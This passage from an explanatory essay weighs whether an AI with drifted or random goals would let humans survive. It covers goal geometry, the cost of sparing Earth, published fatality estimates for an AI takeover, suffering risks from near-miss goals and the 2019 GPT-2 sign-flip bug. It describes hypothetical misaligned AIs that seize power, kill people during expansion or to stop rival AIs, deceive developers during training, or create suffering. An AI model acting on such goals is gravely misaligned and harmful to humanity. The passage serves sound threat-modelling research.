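In their robot-arm experiment, Skalse and colleagues expected the random reward to be orthogonal to the true one. Their estimated distance of 1.38 (not halved) is close to the 1.41 expected for orthogonal rewards, but the sampling errors were so large that this is at most weak confirmation.

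### From "orthogonal" to "indifferent to humans"

An AI whose goal is orthogonal to human values isn't necessarily indifferent to humans, and an indifferent AI could still do them good or harm on balance.

An AI can have a goal orthogonal to human values and still care strongly about people. Suppose human values cover 100 equally important features, and the AI agrees with humans about 50 of them and wants the exact opposite for the other 50. The cosine between the two goals is zero, yet the AI cares about all 100 features as strongly as humans do. An indifferent AI would have a zero for every feature, which a random goal hardly ever has. If 100 of the 1,000 dimensions of goal space concern people, such as whether they are alive, free or in pain, a random goal will on average have a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions. An AI with that goal would have many preferences about people,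 but they would be random. Indifference would be typical only if people made up a tiny part of what goals can be about. That may be true, since most of the universe is far from any human, but it is a claim about the content of goals and doesn't follow from the angles between them.

An AI can be indifferent to humans and still kill them, as a small example shows. An AI decides whether to cover none, a third, two thirds or all of an island with power stations, and it scores these options 0, 1, 2 and 3. The islanders need both electricity and farmland, so they survive only if the stations cover a third or two thirds of the island. The human goal scores those two options 1 and the other two 0. The correlation between the two sets of scores is zero, so the goals are orthogonal. The AI covers the whole island, and everyone dies. The reverse goal, to have as few stations as possible, is also orthogonal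 to the human goal, and an AI with that goal also kills everyone, by leaving them without power.

Some orthogonal goals in this example are harmless. An AI that likes covering a third of the island, dislikes covering two thirds and scores both extremes at zero would cover a third, and the islanders would live. Exactly half of the goals orthogonal to the human one have a deadly option as their first choice. The same is true of goals chosen at random, because half of the options are deadly. Knowing that the AI's goal is orthogonal therefore doesn't help predict whether the islanders survive. Their survival depends on how many options are deadly and which ones the AI prefers.

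Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that an agent's expected reward is a sum over all its possible actions, with each action's reward multiplied by how often the agent takes it and later actions counting for less. If the agent can change its policy in any direction, a small change that improves one goal as fast as possible leaves an orthogonal goal unchanged. But a strong optimiser continues until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, then moves along the edge to a corner. What humans get at that corner depends on the shape of the set as well as on the angle between the goals. Karwowski and colleagues also cite a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a goal that omits some of the features people care about can be arbitrarily bad for people.

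A correlation measured over ordinary outcomes is even less informative, because it leaves out the extremes. If the islanders have only seen power stations cover between a third and two thirds of the land, they have survived every outcome in their records, so building more stations looks harmless.

The angles between goals depend on the environment because STARC distances do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent moving around a grid with a slippery floor, where trying to go right sometimes moves it diagonally, up or down as well as right. On this floor, two reward functions both favour trying to go right and rank all policies the same way. They differ only in how they divide the reward between straight moves and diagonal slips. On a dry floor, where the agent never slips, one favours going right and the other favours going left, so they are exact opposites.

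Unrelated goals can also lead to similar behaviour, because many of them call for the same means. If there are 1,000 possible futures, and each is scored independently at random between 0 and 1 under each goal, an agent that can choose the future gets about 0.999 on average, while one that has to accept a random future gets 0.5. Two such goals have almost no correlation across the 1,000 futures, yet agents with either goal would want to be the one that chooses. Since only one agent can have the final choice, their unrelated goals become a source of conflict. This is a simple version of Bostrom's point about resources.

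In simulations, two agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the researchers deliberately made the goals more alike. The experiments come from a three-part series ending with *Instrumental convergence* (2022), by Edouard Harris and the forum user simonsdsuo. One agent stands for humanity and the other for a powerful AI, and the researchers measure how useful each situation is to each agent, averaged over many possible goals. They consider the set-up a useful model of the long run but not of the transition to it. The results support the argument about means, but the simulated worlds are too simple to show how severe the competition would be in reality.

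### When goals vary along only a few directions

The probabilities in the table assume that goals vary equally in every direction. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, the space behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. A common way to count them is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a paper on how alike language models' answers are, uses as a measure of effective dimension. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the goals along d perpendicular directions, then

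effective dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The effective dimension equals the number of dimensions, d, when all the variances are equal, and 1 when all the variation lies along a single direction. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, uses the effective dimension in place of d when random directions are unevenly spread. The typical size of the cosine between two random goals is then about 1 divided by the square root of the effective dimension.

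A single dominant direction can change these figures greatly. Suppose goals have 1,000 dimensions, one of which accounts for 30% of the total variance, while the other 999 share the rest equally. The effective dimension is then about 11, so the typical size of the cosine is 0.30 instead of 0.03. If the variation is normally distributed, the chance that two random goals have a cosine above 0.5 is about 2%, compared with 1 in 10⁶⁴ when all directions vary equally. The chance of a cosine below −0.5 rises by the same amount, so strong opposition also becomes more common.

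These figures are for two random goals, but human values are a fixed goal and may not be typical. The cosine between a random goal and human values has a typical size of about 0.55 if human values lie along the dominant direction, and below 0.03 if they have no component in that direction. The second figure is slightly lower than it would be if goals varied equally in all directions. A low effective dimension therefore weakens the drift argument only if the features humans care about are among those that vary most from goal to goal.

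Goals might also share a component that the participation ratio leaves out, because researchers usually subtract the average before calculating it. If every goal had half of its squared length in one shared direction and the rest in random ones, any two goals would have a cosine of about 0.5, however many dimensions there were. AIs trained on human writing might well share such a component with humans, though whether it survived would depend on the type of drift.

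No one has measured the effective dimension of the goals that a drifting AI might have, but researchers have measured it for opinions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions in the role of each of 14,000 people from a survey of 28 European countries. Among the 12,442 people with a full set of valid answers, the human answers had an effective dimension of 9.67, compared with 5.03 for Gemini's answers and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's. They conclude that the models answer as if they were applying a simple rule to a few facts about the person.

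If goals varied as these answers do, random goals would be much further from orthogonal. The chance that two of them had a cosine above 0.5 would be 2.4% with 15 equal dimensions, 5.9% with 10 (roughly the human figure), and 16% with 5 (roughly the models' figure). But the survey measured opinions that the models expressed in assigned roles, and its 15 questions capped the effective dimension at 15. The survey is evidence that a list of features can greatly overstate how many independent ways opinions vary, but it doesn't show that an autonomous AI's goals have only five dimensions.

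Close agreement would be rare even in five dimensions. If human values lay within those dimensions and all directions were equally likely, about one random goal in six would be within 60 degrees of them, and about as many would be within 60 degrees of their exact opposite. Only about 0.2% of random goals would have a cosine above 0.95 with human values, meaning an angle of less than about 18 degrees.

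## Goals that let humans survive and goals that share human values

Random goals in a space of many dimensions almost never resemble human values, yet in the island example half of them left the islanders alive. The set of goals that let humans survive is larger than the set that share human values, but how much larger depends on where one draws the boundaries of each set, how many resources an AI needs to keep people alive, and how it divides its resources among the things it cares about.

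### Defining the two regions

The size of the shared-values region depends on how good a future has to be to count as good. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill propose a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. Extinction here means that humans die out and leave no morally valuable successors, so a future without humans can still score highly. Comparisons with gambles define the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5, and near-best if it is worth at least 0.9. The shared-values region is the set of goals that would lead a dominant AI to produce a mostly great future.

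Defining the survivable region requires a rule for who counts as alive. Ryan Greenblatt gives a strict one in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Humans are extinct if every one of them is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Rewiring people into very different people without their informed consent counts as death. So does uploading them (scanning their brains and running the scans on a computer), unless they would accept this on reflection. If the AI later simulates unrelated humans for its own purposes, they don't count as survivors.

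Survival comes in grades, and each grade below includes the ones before it.

1. Some humans kept: at least a few people go on living, perhaps in a shelter or as uploads who accept being uploads.
2. Most people alive: more than half of the people living at the time of the takeover survive it and what follows.
3. Earth intact: the AI also avoids catastrophic damage to the planet.
4. Humans in charge of their future: the survivors govern themselves, and the AI does not steer how they develop, although it may keep the rest of the universe.

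Even a goal that reaches the fourth grade can lie outside the shared-values region. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Some moral views would count this as mostly great. But if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

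Other moral views put an upper limit on how good a future can be, so a small civilisation can come close to it. These views can still be demanding if they count bad things separately and just as strongly. If one solar system of good things is enough to get halfway to the limit, one solar system of bad things takes away as much as the good one added. A single bad star system would then stop a civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars from being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views make the target narrow.

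Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a toy model of how rare mostly great futures might be. In it, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, a mostly great future needs at least half that, 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures reach it. With ten factors, the share is about 0.4%. Since the model assumes that humanity survives, futures with survivors outnumber mostly great ones by about 65 to 1 with five factors and 225 to 1 with ten. However, the number of factors is arbitrary, and the model describes civilisations that nobody is steering towards the best outcome. A civilisation controlled by a single AI may be quite different.

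### What it costs to keep people alive

The fewer resources an AI needs to keep humans alive, the less it has to care about them to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a hole for Earth's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres on a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, so it receives (6,400 / 300 million)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's light. Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, leaving aside the energy lost in producing food.

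Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare humans just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it is $77. He could easily afford to give that away, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it, because he would have to want to. Soares argues similarly in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in people could both mine asteroids and burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel.

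Sparing humans would mainly delay an AI that plans to spread through the universe. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Rapid industrial growth on Earth might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, and an AI would have to slow down to avoid killing people. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a year and probably less than a month. The AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume.

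Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually control. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, also guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. For comparison, a trillionth of what humanity earns in a year is about $100. Such a small share can still be a large amount, since a billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies.

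Survivors might also be a threat to the AI. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop it. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much more energy than the people themselves. If that is right, security adds little to the resources needed for the first three grades. The fourth is harder to reconcile with so many guards, because people who are forbidden to build a competing AI don't fully control their future.

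All these estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humans apply around the time of the takeover. The drift argument is about what happens later, when the AI may have to give up much less. Once it has spread to other galaxies, leaving the survivors one star out of 10²² takes away almost none of its resources and causes no delay. But later drift in the AI's goals makes no difference to people who died in the takeover or the expansion.

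### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Most of this calculation concerns industrial expansion, which Greenblatt expects would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it.

He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, either because they cared about people or because someone else who cared was willing to trade with them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them, or rival AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of about 70% that a small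 motive exists and is enough.

This rises slightly because the AIs might have a much larger motive, which Greenblatt thinks is 30% likely, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that the expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt then adds about 4 percentage points of extinction risk from AIs that actively want to kill or remake people, and about 5 points from AIs that kill to win or keep power. The total extinction risk is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so expected deaths are about half of humanity.

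The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% figure. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little, including through trade, at no more than 10 to 15%. Using that range and leaving the other steps unchanged raises the chance that the expansion kills most people from about 25% to nearly 90%.

Another commenter estimated that an AI takeover would, in expectation, kill about 89% of humanity. The commenter thought that outcomes in which about half of people die were unlikely, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and an AI strong enough to defeat them would probably kill the rest. A commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that over 99% of people would die and, if that happened, a two-thirds chance that nobody would survive, but later lowered both estimates. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%.

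These are considered judgements that don't rest on measurements. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The judgements are also about AIs that have recently come out of training. Such an AI might care about people because its training data was full of them, but a long period of undirected drift could erase that motive and so lower the 85% figure.

### A toy model of an AI with many concerns

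In a simple model, human survival depends heavily on how an AI spends its resources. Suppose the AI has n separate concerns, whose weights are positive and add up to 1, and every combination of weights is equally likely. One concern is human welfare, and humans survive if that concern receives at least a share c of the AI's resources.

With linear returns, spending twice the resources on a concern does twice as much good, so the AI gets the most value by spending everything on the concern with the greatest weight. Each of the n concerns is equally likely to have the greatest weight, so humans survive with probability 1/n. An AI with a million concerns would let humans live one time in a million, even though it always cares about them to some extent.

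With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the resources spent on a concern adds the same amount of value, so the first resources matter far more than later ones. If sᵢ is the share that goes to concern i and wᵢ is its weight, a little more spending on it adds value at the rate wᵢ/sᵢ. The best division makes this rate the same for every concern. Since both the weights and the shares add up to 1, each concern's share must equal its weight, and humans survive if their weight is at least c. The combinations of weights that satisfy this form a smaller copy of the whole set. It has n − 1 dimensions, and each of its edges is 1 − c times as long, so

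chance of survival = (1 − c)^(n−1).

Using Greenblatt's rough prices, a billionth for Earth and a trillionth for uploads, the model gives these chances:

| Number of concerns | Linear returns | Logarithmic returns, Earth intact | Logarithmic returns, uploads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
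| 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | effectively 0 | 0.37 |

Under logarithmic returns, people are fairly safe as long as the number of concerns, n, is well below 1/c, because the average weight is 1/n. The table also shows how many more goals can qualify under a looser standard of survival. With a million concerns, almost every goal that would preserve humans as uploads would also keep Earth intact. With 10 billion concerns, goals that would preserve humans as uploads are about 20,000 times as common as goals that would keep Earth intact.

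The gap between survival and shared values also depends on returns. In this model, the survivable region is much larger than the shared-values region only if returns diminish. Suppose that a mostly great future requires at least half of the AI's resources to go to human welfare. With logarithmic returns and n concerns, the chance of that is (1/2)^(n−1). For eleven concerns, this is about 1 in 1,000, while survival is almost certain. With linear returns, the AI gives all its resources to the heaviest concern, so humans get either everything or nothing, and survival and a mostly great future each have a 1/n chance.

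Even slightly diminishing returns make humans much more likely to survive. If doubling the resources for a concern multiplies the value it yields by 1.87 instead of 2 (value is proportional to the share of resources raised to the power 0.9), the AI divides its resources in proportion to the tenth power of each concern's weight. This strongly favours the heaviest concerns, but with a million concerns, humans still get the billionth of the resources they need about 10% of the time, compared with one time in a million under exactly linear returns. If doubling the resources multiplies the value by 1.41, humans get that share about 96% of the time.

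Human survival might instead be a one-off good: the AI values it once, by a fixed amount, and has linear returns on everything else. It then spares people only if it values their survival more than what it could do with the resources needed. One of Greenblatt's commenters imagines an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, so that eight billion lives are worth 8 million stars. The commenter offers this as an AI that would spare people, and it would if that took only a single solar system. But a year's delay would lose it a billionth of 10²² stars, which is 10 trillion stars. The longest delay it would accept is about 25 seconds. To accept the full year, it would have to value each life as highly as 1,250 stars. For uploads, which would take a trillionth of the stars, a little over one star per life would be enough.

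Another commenter illustrated the same objection with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. People often behave this way. Even someone fairly utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have this reluctance.

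Developers may be able to influence an AI's returns to resources. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a written description of risk aversion to train language models to be averse to risk over their own resources. The form of risk aversion they chose implies that the value of extra resources falls towards zero as an agent gets richer. On a benchmark whose format they had never seen in training, these models did about as well as models trained on it directly. For two of the four models tested, the trait also carried over better to unfamiliar situations.

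Dhoot and colleagues want misaligned AIs to be risk-averse, so that they prefer deals with humans to the gamble of a rebellion. After a takeover, risk aversion would also make a billionth of the AI's vast resources worth almost nothing to it, so even a small one-off value on human survival could outweigh that loss. But if the AI were risk-averse about its total resources instead of about each concern separately, it would still use everything on the concern it weighted most. Risk aversion would therefore give an AI that did not value human survival separately no reason to use resources on it, and drift might remove the trait anyway.

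The model also assumes that the AI can move resources freely from one concern to another. In reality its choice depends on which outcomes are possible, so an AI that gives human welfare positive weight could still leave humans with nothing. Cross and colleagues study agents that value every attribute humans value, and always want more of each, but trade them off at different rates. They look at outcomes in which no attribute could increase without another decreasing. If humans rate even one such outcome as terrible, some agent of this kind will choose it. In their example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but ends up serving as many meals as it can with no satisfaction at all.

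### Would a trillionth of kindness be enough?

Christiano and Soares have argued over whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would let them survive. Christiano defines kindness as a willingness to help whatever weak creatures exist get what they want. Humans are not very kind to cows, but he thinks they would devote far more than a millionth of their resources to weaker beings. He thinks an AI would need to devote only about a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive. It would be odd to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

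One objection is that kindness is a human peculiarity, like a taste for ice cream, and that people expect it in other minds only because they have it themselves. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it, so the question does not come from a human quirk. Training also gives AIs reasons to be kind, since they imitate humans and do better when they treat humans well. Christiano does take seriously one difference between evolution and AI training, which is that evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever, but developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kindness were a serious disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear.

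Soares accepts that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way might well give them an enjoyable future. But in his essay he writes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to their book, where they argue that giving an AI some human-like values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight.

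Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate several ways an AI that cares about "free people getting what they want" could interpret that goal. It might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including somebody's eventual wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real outcome to be stranger than these examples.

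They also argue that the AI's other preferences would distort its concern for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them. The resources needed to keep humans alive would not prevent this, because altered humans would need about as much as unaltered ones. If the AI gives a weight of one billionth to preserving humans as they are, a single other preference with twice that weight that strongly favors changing them could outweigh it.

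Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary kindness. Someone who is trying to help creatures and finds that they hate the proposed help will try something else or leave them alone. An AI does not need a complete theory of what people would want after ideal reflection to see that they do not want to die. Soares doubts that even humans would be so restrained. He thinks that if they met a young alien species, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Many of the people it warped would count as dead by Greenblatt's definition.

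In terms of the toy model, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that one of the AI's concerns is human welfare, in a form that humans would recognise and that is separate from everything else the AI wants. Yudkowsky also rejects the assumption that all of the AI's desires have diminishing returns. He expects that at least one of its many desires would always benefit from a little more energy, which is enough to make it want all of the Sun's output. He adds that even if Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of randomly chosen things, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. This matches the lower rows of the table, where the number of concerns is much greater than 1/c and even logarithmic returns do not save Earth.

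Christiano argues that an AI has more reason to care about people than about an arbitrary arrangement of matter, because people created it and have dealt with it throughout its existence. He therefore rejects treating human welfare as just one of n interchangeable concerns. He also argues that an AI with many varied preferences is more likely to have a kind one, whereas in the toy model extra concerns only reduce the share that goes to humans.

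The two effects can work together. Suppose an AI has a billion equally weighted concerns, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being kind in the way people need. The chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. With logarithmic returns, a kind concern would receive a billionth of the AI's resources, just enough to preserve Earth. If each concern's chance were one in a trillion, because kindness had to take exactly the right form, the chance of at least one kind concern would fall to about 0.1%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and this is much of what Christiano and Soares disagree about.

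Drift would weaken some of Christiano's reasons more than others. After enough drift, an AI would lose any concern for people that came from their having made it or from its having learned from their writing. It might still have many unrelated preferences, and some of those might concern the weak creatures around it. It could also prefer that those creatures suffer or disappear, a possibility the toy model leaves out by making every weight positive.

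## Indifferent, hostile and almost-right goals

If an AI can dislike people as well as care about them, its possible goals also differ in whether they are indifferent to humans, hostile to them, or close to what humans want.

The paperclip maximiser, which has no preferences about people, is an indifferent AI.

In an essay on slightly misaligned AI on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives an extreme example of a hostile AI, which he calls SignFlip. The AI contains a perfect representation of human values, V, but a cosmic ray flips the sign, so it maximises −V. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

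His example of an almost-right AI is MisconfiguredMinds. Humans ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

An AI whose goal is to eliminate humans will kill them all, but one whose goal is to make humans suffer has to keep some alive. The goal of causing suffering therefore belongs to the survivable region, as do many almost-right goals. This makes a large survivable region less reassuring than it sounds, because some goals in it lead to futures that people might consider worse than extinction.

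### Weights above and below zero

Suppose each goal is a direction in a space where one axis is human welfare, and a goal's weight on welfare is the cosine of its angle with that axis. Every goal with a positive weight has a mirror image with an equally large negative weight, so if all directions are equally likely, hostile goals are exactly as common as friendly ones.

In 1,000 dimensions, about 99.8% of goals have a weight on human values between −0.1 and 0.1. Less than 0.1% are above that range, and less than 0.1% are below it. SignFlip, the exact reverse of human values, is as rare as a perfect match with them.

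A small negative weight can still do enormous harm if the AI has diminishing returns. With logarithmic returns and a negative weight of one billionth, the AI in the toy model would spend a billionth of its resources, or about 10 trillion of the 10²² reachable stars, on making people's lives go badly. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds, so those stars could hold 10³⁸ victims. The paper defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as an outcome with vastly more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth. The diminishing returns that protect humans when the weight is positive therefore make an s-risk more likely when it is negative. With linear returns, the AI would ignore both small likes and small dislikes.

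The harm also depends on what the AI dislikes. An AI that dislikes the existence of people has nothing left to do once it has killed everyone, but one that dislikes people being well off can keep creating more people and making them miserable.

Tomasik makes a similar point about goals that change sign. If a paperclip maximiser became a paperclip minimiser, the universe would lose only the few paperclips that would otherwise have existed. A goal of minimising suffering is riskier. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, the goal can prevent at most that millionth, but its reverse would create the maximum. A chance of reversal above one in a million would therefore make the goal harmful on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall.

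The equal numbers of friendly and hostile goals come from assuming that all directions are equally likely. Sotala and Gloor think that humans are more likely to optimise the future for what they value than for the opposite, since nobody values a bad outcome for its own sake. A newly trained AI might inherit some of this bias, and Greenblatt attributed only about 4 percentage points of extinction risk to AIs that actively want to kill or remake people. Undirected drift would gradually erase the bias.

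### Near misses around a small target

Suppose a goal is a hit if it lies within a distance of 1 from human values, and a near miss if it lies between 1 and 2. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power n. In 100 dimensions, the ball of radius 2 has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the volume of the ball of radius 1, so near misses make up almost all of it. Even a ball of radius 1.1 has about 14,000 times the volume of the ball of radius 1.

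These ratios give the odds only if goals are spread evenly around the target, but developers aim at the centre. Suppose they make an independent, normally distributed error in each of the 100 dimensions. The squares of the errors add up, so the total distance is usually close to ten times the typical error in one dimension:

| Typical error in each dimension | Hit | Near miss | Wide miss |
|---|---|---|---|
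| 0.08 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 48% | almost 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.9% | 99.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.15 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | almost 0 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.24 | almost 0 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

In this model, halving the error from 0.24 to 0.12 turns almost all the wide misses into near misses but produces hardly any hits. Tomasik describes the same pattern as a curve. The near-miss risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody aims at human values, then rises to a maximum and falls back to zero with perfect research. More research can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the maximum people are on.

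Researchers disagree about which side that is. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, by the forum user MichaelStJules (2021), asked whether safety work might increase the risk of astronomical suffering. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied by comparing alignment to darts. The bullseye has a high score, some other parts of the board have very negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. Byrnes thinks that developers will easily hit the board, because everyone wants their AI to do what they intend and the obvious methods will roughly achieve that. Better aim would then bring them closer to the bullseye. He added that researchers who expect other kinds of AI might disagree, since an AI that deceived its developers in training could end up with a random goal.

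MichaelStJules doubted that closer alignment would help, even if every AI's goals were at least roughly aligned, because a more closely aligned AI might be more interested in creating sentient beings and so might create more that could suffer.

### Why an almost-right goal might be the worst

An indifferent AI has little reason to create minds. Byrnes argues that suffering minds are a very specific arrangement of matter, so an AI that optimised for something random would almost certainly produce none, unless the AI itself could suffer. An almost-right AI creates minds on purpose because humans want minds to exist, and it repeats any mistake about what those minds need wherever it creates them.

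Tomasik gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election. Hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A member of the campaign's IT staff meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

An AI could also copy the wrong human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. If an AI gave too much weight to a value like that, it might consider preventing pain less important. They conclude that a small change to a recipe for utopia could lead to far more suffering than a completely alien goal.

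An indifferent AI might create many minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI might build worker robots that feel pain if pain were the most efficient way to control them. It might also study humans by running simulations of them that are detailed enough to be conscious.

Tomasik has similar doubts about his own argument. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would not try to avoid it in its simulations. Many almost-right AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and so create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. He thinks MisconfiguredMinds would contain much less suffering for its size than SignFlip, because nothing would be optimising for suffering. SignFlip and more realistic cases like it might still be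 bad enough to make near misses the greatest danger, but he has no firm opinion.

### How many errors are mild?

Most small errors may do little damage. In the railway junction example, humans value the four states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Suppose the AI shares these values except for one state, picked at random, which it gives a random value between 0 and 1. It still makes the best choice 75% of the time, turns one train needlessly 22.5% of the time, and causes a crash 2.5% of the time.

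Larger errors are tolerable if humans would be fully satisfied with many outcomes. Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if optimising for it is certain to bring about the worst outcome eventually. If humans consider 10 states out of 100 perfect and don't rate all the others equally, an AI must be wrong about at least 11 states before its goal can be catastrophic, because it has to undervalue all 10 perfect states and overvalue a terrible one.

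An AI with more options has more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose it chooses among a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9 to humans, and it gives random values to 1% of them. About 1,000 of those values will be above 0.9, so the AI will almost certainly choose a state it has misjudged, and how good that state is for humans will be a matter of luck.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* expects a non-trivial fraction of the approximations to human values that an AI might learn to be catastrophic, and a non-trivial fraction to turn out well. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page of their supplement, they accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but they deny that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly acceptable future. An AI could behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good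 outcome later.

### The sign-flip bug of 2019

OpenAI accidentally reversed a model's goal in 2019. Its researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the researchers rewarded GPT-2 for text that this network rated highly. They also penalized it for straying too far from natural language.

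Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for departing from the original language model. Training therefore rewarded text that would get the lowest ratings while still keeping it close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so GPT-2 quickly learned to write only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, as workers can on a Toyota production line.

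The incident shows that reversing a system's goal can leave its skills intact. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the standards in the instructions given to raters, and it did no serious damage.

It prompted a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether something similar could happen with a much more powerful AI. One participant argued that for that to happen, almost everything else about the AI would have to work perfectly. In particular, the AI would need a correct description of human values, because otherwise it would use people for fuel and building material.

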